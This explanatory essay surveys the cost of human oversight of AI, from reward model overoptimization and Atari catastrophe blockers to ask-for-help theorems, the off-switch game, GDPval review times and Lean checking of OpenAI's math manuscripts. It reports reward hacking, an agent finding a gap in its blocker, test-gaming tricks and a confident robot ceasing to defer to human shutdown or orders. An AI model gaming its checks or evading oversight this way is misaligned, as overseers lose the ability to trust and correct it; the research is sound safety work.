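Reward models have a similar weakness, because training changes the outputs they score. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers from an early version of a language model. RLHF then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and these become less like the ones people compared. The reward model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and RLHF reinforces those that get too high a score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers with apologies, whatever else they contained.

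This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled up to 90,000 training comparisons for smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The true gain followed this formula:

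**true gain = d × (α − β × d)**

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how much the reward model helps at first, and β how quickly its errors offset that help. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The smaller reward model's score continues to rise, so a developer who watches only that score wouldn't notice the decline.

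Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher true scores and less overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times instead of once made no difference. Using a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion didn't make overoptimization worse. But Gao and colleagues warned that a much more capable model might learn to manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not do.

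A common remedy is to pause training, have people compare the current model's answers, train a new reward model on those comparisons and then continue. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest chat models to write the answers, so that the reward model was trained on answers like those it would score.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such rounds from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds of labelling divide the distance d into equal steps, the final true score rises by β × d × log(k). Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the steps became very small. More rounds also don't remove the error caused by random noise in the reward model.

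Later results support labelling fresh answers. Asghari and colleagues found that periodic RLHF, which collects about 25,600 new labels between updates, did much better than offline RLHF. More frequent updates help further, but retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computation, so their online method adjusts the existing models instead.

Developers can also correct for part of the drift without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons while the language model is being trained, with more weight on answers that the language model is now likely to give. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It probably works less well when the language model starts giving kinds of answers that are rare in the old comparisons, since there is then little to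 reweight.

New labels don't help if the judge is wrong. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, some models trained with a weak AI judge won over 90% of comparisons according to that judge, but their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Human judges make such mistakes too. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced that behavior.

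### How much more labels help

Each further improvement requires many more comparisons than the last. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest true reward a developer could reach before overoptimization set in grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

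If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to one million would raise it by 41%, and raising it by another 41% would take a trillion comparisons. The theory also implies that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the square of d in the OpenAI formula, can safely grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer therefore needs far more labels to safely train further against the same reward model.

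On the same curve, a billion labels would produce only about 22% more gain than a million. When extra labels add so little, a modest improvement in method can match the gain from a very large number of them, so the thousandfold projection may reflect only a modest improvement. However, Aouad and colleagues fixed their pairs in advance and leave open whether choosing them during training would change the pattern.

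The evidence therefore suggests that developers can reach a given level of performance with fewer labels, but none of these studies found a point at which labelling could stop. A developer who can get the same performance from 100,000 labels as from a million can cut the labelling budget by 90%. If the tenfold saving still held at a million labels, collecting that many would raise the performance gain by only about 8%.

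## Systems that ask for help while they act

Training labels can't cover every situation an agent will meet, and some mistakes are too harmful for the agent to learn by making them. A person can instead supervise the agent while it acts and step in less often as it learns. The work this saves depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which actions need a check.

### Teaching a program to block mistakes

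Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested an early version of this idea on three Atari games. They defined one catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

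Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames, short of the goal of zero.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably missed this because the position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which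 cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The person could stop watching after a few hours, but the blocker had to keep running. In Pong, a comparison agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked never stopped causing them. Such agents forget what they learned earlier as they continue to learn. Even after one had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. But a single blocker could serve many agents. The one for Pong also stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes.

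### Why watching a better agent costs more

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human work with a simple formula:

**human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That comes to about 4.4 hours of watching, or a little over two minutes per example.

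After about 200,000 frames, the agent had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of non-stop watching, or about 22 hours per example. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers treat as the human limit, the work would take two weeks.

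If an agent fails half as often, a person has to watch it for twice as long, on average, to see each failure. Some failures also occur only late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all.

One remedy is to collect examples early, while the agent still fails often, or to use an agent that seeks out failures in a simulation. But the Road Runner agent found its new way of dying only after long training, so early examples may not resemble later failures. Another remedy is to let the person take breaks while the agent is in familiar, safe situations. Saunders and colleagues point out that the program that decides when to call the person back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

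A blocker that acts only at the last moment also can't prevent a catastrophe that an earlier mistake has made unavoidable, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses a learned model of its environment to predict several steps ahead. Several blockers check the predicted path, and the system changes course early if they find a likely catastrophe. In simulated control tasks, this system caused fewer catastrophes than the comparison methods, including a version of the Atari method. The blockers still have to learn from a person's judgments or from explicit safety rules.

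### What a mentor makes possible

An agent can ask for help when it reaches an unfamiliar situation, so that a person doesn't have to watch everything it does. This applies the idea behind active learning to actions instead of training labels. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), examines how rarely an agent can ask and still stay safe.

At each step in their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs:

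**chance of avoiding catastrophe = payoff at step 1 × payoff at step 2 × … × payoff at step T**

Small risks compound quickly over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. To have a 99% chance, it must be about 99.999% safe at each step.

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also want the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

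Without help, an agent can't learn while reliably avoiding disaster, because any untried action could be disastrous and the agent can find out only by trying it. Plaut and colleagues proved that even access to a mentor isn't enough in general. For example, inputs might be spread along a line divided into many short sections, where one of two actions is safe in each section and the agent can't infer which from the other sections. If there are far more sections than queries to the mentor, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even if the mentor would never cause one.

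The problem can be solved under two main assumptions. The first is that lessons carry over between similar situations: if the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. The second is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of rules that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The mentor also has to be safe, because the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

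The algorithm mostly follows a learned policy, which it updates by querying the mentor at random. It also asks for help if the input is too far from every earlier one where it asked for help and the mentor took the action that the agent is about to take. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, the number of queries grows no faster than this, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

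**number of queries = T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))**

The exponent is 5/6 for inputs with one dimension and 41/42 for inputs with ten. Since it is always below 1, the share of steps with a query approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

### A falling rate and a rising total

When queries grow sublinearly, their total cost can keep rising even as the query rate falls. For example, if queries grew with the square root of the number of steps, which is slower than this theorem guarantees, an agent would make 100 queries in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. Its average query rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

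Whether the annual cost of oversight rises depends on how much work the agent does. If it takes a million steps every year, it makes 1,000 queries in the first year and about 410 in the second. But if it takes ten million steps in the second year, it makes about 2,300 queries, even though it has learned to ask less often per step.

### Guarantees for other kinds of agents

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and asks for help when they disagree. Suppose one model gives action A a 90% chance and action B 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The agent uses the lower figure for each action, so it takes A 60% of the time and B 10%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30%. As evidence brings the plausible models closer together,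 it asks less often.

The researchers proved that the cubes of the query probabilities add up to a finite number, however long the agent runs, so the expected number of queries over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). They also bounded the probability of bad events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

In a simulated travel agency, an agent learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time, and no client left. But clients requested a restaurant on only about three-eighths of those steps, and the agent had nothing to decide on the others, so it asked for help with about 4% of its decisions.

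The theorem is almost uninformative for this example, because its upper limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities is over 10^44, while the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The proof also assumes that one of the agent's models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the mentor approach to agents that must also do useful work in a world where some actions can't be undone. They lowered the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2), but describe the result as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. Their agent starts with no data, so it must use queries to cover the whole range of possible situations. They expect that an initial set of examples would considerably reduce the number of queries. If so, collecting labels before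 deployment would reduce the number of reviews needed afterwards.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use an agent's expectations to decide when it should ask for help. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it treats an unfamiliar situation as a risk of large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's behaviour.

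The number of exploratory steps the mentor takes grows roughly as T^(2/3), but the expected number of safety interventions stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. That limit is proportional to L and can be enormous. To guarantee that the agent won't be the first to cause a given kind of catastrophe, L must double with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise that kind of catastrophe. A 100-bit program would require an L of about 10^30, leaving out constants. The ideal version of the agent also cannot be computed, and its caution rules out some harmless new actions.

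The table compares how these limits grow, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source of the rate | Growth in queries | First 10,000 steps | First million steps | Increase in steps that halves the query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root illustration | T^(1/2) | 100 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| Cohen and colleagues; Ebtekar and Cohen | T^(2/3) | 460 | 10,000 | 8 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025, one dimension | T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 32,000 | 16 times |
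| Plaut and colleagues, 2025, ten dimensions | T^(21/22) | 6,600 | 530,000 | 4.2 million times |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024, one dimension | T^(5/6) | 2,200 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024, ten dimensions | T^(41/42) | 8,000 | 720,000 | 4.4 trillion times |

These are upper limits, and a real agent may ask far less often, as the one in the travel agency did. But under the mentor theorems, with ten dimensions, an agent could ask about most of its first million decisions and stay within the 2024 limit, or about half and stay within the 2025 one. The theorems also assume the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which the 2025 paper calls a major open problem.

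The number of queries can also be a poor measure of the human time a system requires. A backup driver who takes over once an hour still has to sit in the car for the whole hour. Oversight takes less human time if the action can wait, because the system can hold it until a person is free to look. Grouping the queries can help too. Cohen and colleagues describe a robot-learning method that, once it starts querying a person, continues until its estimated error is well below the level that triggered the first query. It makes more queries in total but interrupts the person less often.

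If no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) proved that this can work under some conditions, but not when every input is far from anything the agent has learned. Abstaining saves review time but leaves some work undone.

### Choosing when a robot should ask

Robotics researchers have tried many rules for deciding when a system should ask for help. *When and What to Teach* (2026) traces several of them to DAgger, a 2011 method that assumes unlimited access to an expert. A later version asks only when it predicts that the learner will depart from what the expert would do, and another aims for a set number of interventions. The paper's own method, for agents that use websites, uses past results to estimate whether the teacher could solve the current problem, since asking is wasteful if the teacher can't help.

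Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule called SPARQ on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube. The robot asks for help when its performance gets worse or hasn't improved for a while. It can make only a fixed number of queries and must pause after each one.

| When the robot asks | Success rate | Share of query budget used | Queries per success | Return after query costs |
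|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ needed half as many queries as asking at every step, but random querying did just as well with slightly fewer. Muraleedharan and J H think this is because the task was simple and help was about equally useful at many moments. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks and point out that it spreads its queries more evenly, which may be less tiring for people. They haven't yet tested it on a physical robot or checked how much the results vary between training runs.

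The last column also depends on the price of a query. At the price the researchers assumed, asking at every step gave the highest return, because the savings from asking less often didn't make up for the small loss elsewhere. If the expert were more expensive, asking less often could give a higher return.

### When a confident machine stops deferring

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*, shows how a machine's confidence affects its reasons to ask. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how the human would value a certain action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off, which has a value of zero. The robot's incentive to wait is:

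**incentive to wait = expected value of waiting − expected value of the better alternative**

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is harmful. The table shows the expected values for a robot that is 80% sure the action is good and for one that is 99% sure.

| Robot's choice | 80% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Wait for a human who never makes a mistake | 8.0 | 9.9 |
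| Wait for a human who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time | 7.4 | 9.4 |

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting, but the advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.2 as the robot becomes surer, and disappears when the robot is certain. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the less confident robot should still wait, while the more confident one should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

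The game doesn't count the human's time against the payoff. If each review subtracted 1 from the payoff, the robot that is 99% sure would do better to act at once, even with a perfect human, while the less confident robot would still do better to wait. So as a robot learns what people want, it has more reason to stop asking, which saves reviews at little risk if its confidence is justified.

If a robot is too confident, the human loses a safeguard. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 80% of the time. It acts at once and achieves an average value of 4, when waiting for the imperfect human would have achieved 7.4. The number of reviews falls just as it would if the robot's confidence were justified.

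Making the robot less certain than the evidence justifies isn't a good solution, because the robot then achieves less for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss was larger when the robot had more possible actions, and concluded that incentives for oversight may be harder to create as decisions become more complex. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

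Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a similar robot that receives an order from a human in each of many rounds. The robot uses the orders to infer what the human values, and may instead take an action that it estimates to be better. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. With a correct model, the ideal robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the human sometimes gives bad orders.

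The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer, because the robot was more obedient at first and still reached the best possible performance in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend making the model too complex rather than too simple.

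They also tested a way for the robot to detect features missing from its model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model would have led to the same action. At this early stage, a good model should nearly always match the human's orders, so frequent mismatches suggest that a feature is missing, and the robot then continues to obey. This improved results when features were missing and did not change final performance when they weren't.

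The check takes little effort, but it may miss a preference that matters only in rare situations, since that preference may not affect the first ten orders. The 2024 mentor algorithm offers some protection against such gaps because it also queries at random in familiar situations. But the longer the agent is due to run, the smaller the share of steps with random queries.

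## Why each judgment costs more as the work gets harder

Asking people fewer questions saves money only if the price of each answer doesn't rise too much. A person needed 0.8 seconds to judge one observation from Pong. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, asked professionals to judge finished work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed work on a task.

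GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared AI models' work with a human professional's on a core set of 220 tasks, with neither labeled.

### What takes the time

Reviewers spend much of their time reading, because they have to understand the request and check the result against its source files. Some GDPval tasks had as many as 38 of these files.

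The faults also become harder to see as models improve. At first, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which anyone would notice on opening the file. A longer prompt that told the model to inspect its own pages removed them all. Reviewers still have to check the cleaner files for faults such as a wrong figure in a table, and finding one may mean repeating the calculation.

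Experts also disagree with each other. Two GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had two possible verdicts, one of them right, and graders made independent mistakes at the same rate, each grader would be right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time. But three reviews of 109 minutes each would take 327 minutes, nearly as long as the 404 minutes a professional would need to do the average task by hand.

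### The price of expert judgment

Harder work also needs reviewers who charge more. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for people who train AI models at $31 an hour in early 2026. Mercor, which recruits such people for AI companies, cut the hourly rate for simple labelling work on its Meta projects from $21 to $16 in late 2025, according to the technology site AI Productivity.

Specialists earn much more. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor advertises an average of $86 an hour for its experts, who use detailed rubrics to grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs. At the extreme, some AI gig workers make $1,000 an hour, according to an Advisor Perspectives headline (2026). Mercor passes on only 60% to 70% of its gross revenue to contractors, according to the research firm Sacra, so an average hour of expert work costs an AI company roughly $123 to $143.

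The time a judgment takes affects its cost more than the hourly rate does. A one-minute comparison at $31 an hour costs 52 cents, while a 109-minute review at $86 an hour costs $156, or 300 times as much. The higher rate accounts for a factor of 2.8 and the extra time for a factor of 109. If a developer needed only a tenth as many labels, as in Google DeepMind's study, but had to replace one-minute comparisons with these expert reviews, the developer would still spend 30 times as much.

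Total spending on human data is rising quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that one supplier's annualised revenue from this work rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. The commentator willdepue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that data suppliers together take in about $7 billion a year. In *The Data Factory*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, the head of the data company Labelbox put spending at over $1 billion a year for each leading Western AI company, though he has an interest in the market looking large. These figures don't separate higher prices from larger quantities, so they can't show how much the cost of a single judgment has risen.

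Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That ratio probably overstates the importance of human data, because the computing figure leaves out the experiments before a final run and the cost of building data centres, while the revenue figure includes work for other models.

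### How review becomes the largest cost

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves in ordinary work. In their simplest case, a professional gives the model one try, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

**expected time = model time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × human time**

The professional reviews the model's work on every task, but does the task by hand only when the model fails. Suppose a task takes 400 minutes by hand and 100 minutes to review, and the model's own time is negligible.

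| Acceptance rate | Review | Redoing rejected work | Total | Review as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 minutes | 300 minutes | 400 minutes | 25% |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 200 minutes | 300 minutes | 33% |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 40 minutes | 140 minutes | 71% |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 4 minutes | 104 minutes | 96% |

If the professional accepts only 25% of the model's work, the model saves no time, because reviewing all of its work takes as long as doing the accepted part by hand. Above 75% acceptance, review takes up most of the professional's time. Even a perfect model would make the professional only four times as fast if someone still reviewed everything.

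The review takes 100 minutes in every row, so greater reliability raises review's share of the total cost but not the cost of each review. Each review costs more when people use a more reliable model for bigger tasks. If review always took a quarter of the time needed to do the work, a 40-hour project would need ten hours of review. GDPval doesn't establish that this proportion stays constant, and a long piece of work could be easier or harder to check than several short ones.

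The study's figures show how much of a model's apparent advantage disappears once review is included. They are based on average times of 404 minutes for the work and 109 minutes for the review. The model's work counts as acceptable only when graders preferred it to the professional's. A speed-up below 1 means the professional would have been faster alone.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
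|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional with no review, but with one try and a review it saved about 11% of the professional's time. In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. For GPT-5 that takes about 2.6 attempts on average, and nearly all of the remaining time is review.

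These estimates are probably too pessimistic about the models. Other experts who rated the work on which GPT-5 had lost most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so a manager might have used it. The calculation also leaves out anything a reviewer learns from a failed attempt and the review that a professional's own work often gets. Reviewers would presumably accept more work from newer models. With the study's times, 90% acceptance would reduce the total to about 150 minutes, including 109 minutes of review.

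The formula also leaves out the harm done when people use bad work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing efforts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which comes to less than 2% of all tasks. The average review cost $86 at ordinary US wages. If reviewers caught every catastrophe, preventing that harm would alone justify reviewing every task once the average catastrophe cost more than about $4,700. If catastrophes were ten times rarer, that threshold would rise to $47,000. The case for reviewing everything therefore weakens as a model becomes more reliable, unless people also give it higher-stakes work.

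### Work that a computer can check

Review costs much less when a computer can check whether an answer is right. A programmer can write tests for software and run them on any number of attempts. Developers also use such tests in training, along with the known answers to mathematics problems.

Somebody still has to write the tests or answers. SkyRL-SQL, a project that trained a model to turn questions into database queries, spent $360 on computing for training. Zhu and Kang estimated that its 600 high-quality examples would have cost about $60,000 to produce, assuming $100 each. But a developer can reuse every example. If the model tries each problem 100 times, the examples cost $1 per attempt, and at 1,000 tries they cost 10 cents. A company that needs a one-off report would use its test only once, so it can't spread the cost this way.

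A model can also learn to pass a test without doing the job. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, it can pass by storing the three sorted lists. Catalini and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Developers therefore have to read some of the passing solutions, look for tricks and repair the tests. They may need to repeat this as training continues, because new tricks can appear late. The Road Runner agent, for example, found a gap in its blocker only after 16 million frames.

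A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes an AI system that translated the compression program zlib into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and proved that the new code was correct. Such a proof still depends on how people define "correct". For instance, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the requirement that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, but it wouldn't compress anything. People have to notice that the requirement is incomplete.

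### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest recent test of these methods was in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

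The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

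A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long proof, and a reader has to follow the argument closely to see that it matters. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The real figure could be much higher or lower. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, relayed one reader's view that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. Another reader had asked Claude to rewrite one of them and got a clearer version. Better writing may therefore be an easy way to reduce the time review takes.

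About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, and a sign error that breaks the argument will make the check fail. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid repeated manual checking, since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

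### What people still have to check

A computer can check that a Lean proof establishes the theorem as stated, but people have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

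Lean would expose that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. It would not expose a statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the full result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that the paper came with code could still assume so.

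An expert can usually compare a statement with its Lean version quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and someone who wants to be sure of the statement has to read the about 5,600 lines that contain the relevant definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

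Running the check also takes computing power, though this is easier to buy than an expert's attention. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena reports that a personal computer ran out of memory checking it, but a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory succeeded.

The same gap between paper and code appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere. OpenAI claimed to have found a counterexample and released a Lean proof with it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, but the papers also contain broader claims,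 including that infinitely many exist.

Specialists in formal proof want to reduce this work by building shared, carefully checked definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it as fast as possible could cause lasting damage. Their approach would take more work at first, because experts would have to check the definitions, but later reviewers could rely on them.

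### Does automation get cheaper faster than checking?

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it follow different rules:

**cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing × knowledge)**

**cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ reviewer's experience**

Doubling the available computing power halves the cost to automate but does not change the cost to verify. The feedback delay is the time until someone can see whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for an investment in a new company. The delay counts as a cost even if the reviewer spends little time on the work, because the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome until the result is known.

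Experience makes reviewers faster but also raises their wages. If a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but charges three times as much, each judgment costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". Mercor's average rate for experts is 2.8 times its average for AI trainers in general, so an expert would have to judge the same work 2.8 times as fast to cost no more. This comparison doesn't apply to many difficult tasks, because a non-expert couldn't judge the work at all.

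In the model, firms pay for a review only if it costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. They will spend more where failures are expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, firms use the system without expert review or check only a sample. This may also explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first, since a user can judge their output in seconds.

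GDPval supports the claim that checking costs far more than automated work. GPT-5's attempt at an average task cost about 76 cents, and reviewing it cost $86. But the study doesn't show the gap widening. It used the same review time for all four models, so it can't tell us whether better work takes longer to check. GPT-5's work was also much better than GPT-4o's, but each attempt cost about ten times as much.

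The manuscripts without code fit the argument well, since three hours of computing can produce a result that takes an expert days to check. Lean proofs fit it less well, because computers reduce the work of checking them. The result is also available as soon as the check finishes, whereas a referee might take months. An expert still has to read the statement, but that can be a small fraction of the proof. The second equation leaves out checking by computer because it assumes that only people verify results. The widening gap follows largely from that assumption.

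The argument is most convincing for work whose success nobody can define in advance, such as a business strategy. A proof checker can't shorten the wait for the strategy's results, and short-term measures such as quarterly sales can look good while the strategy is failing.

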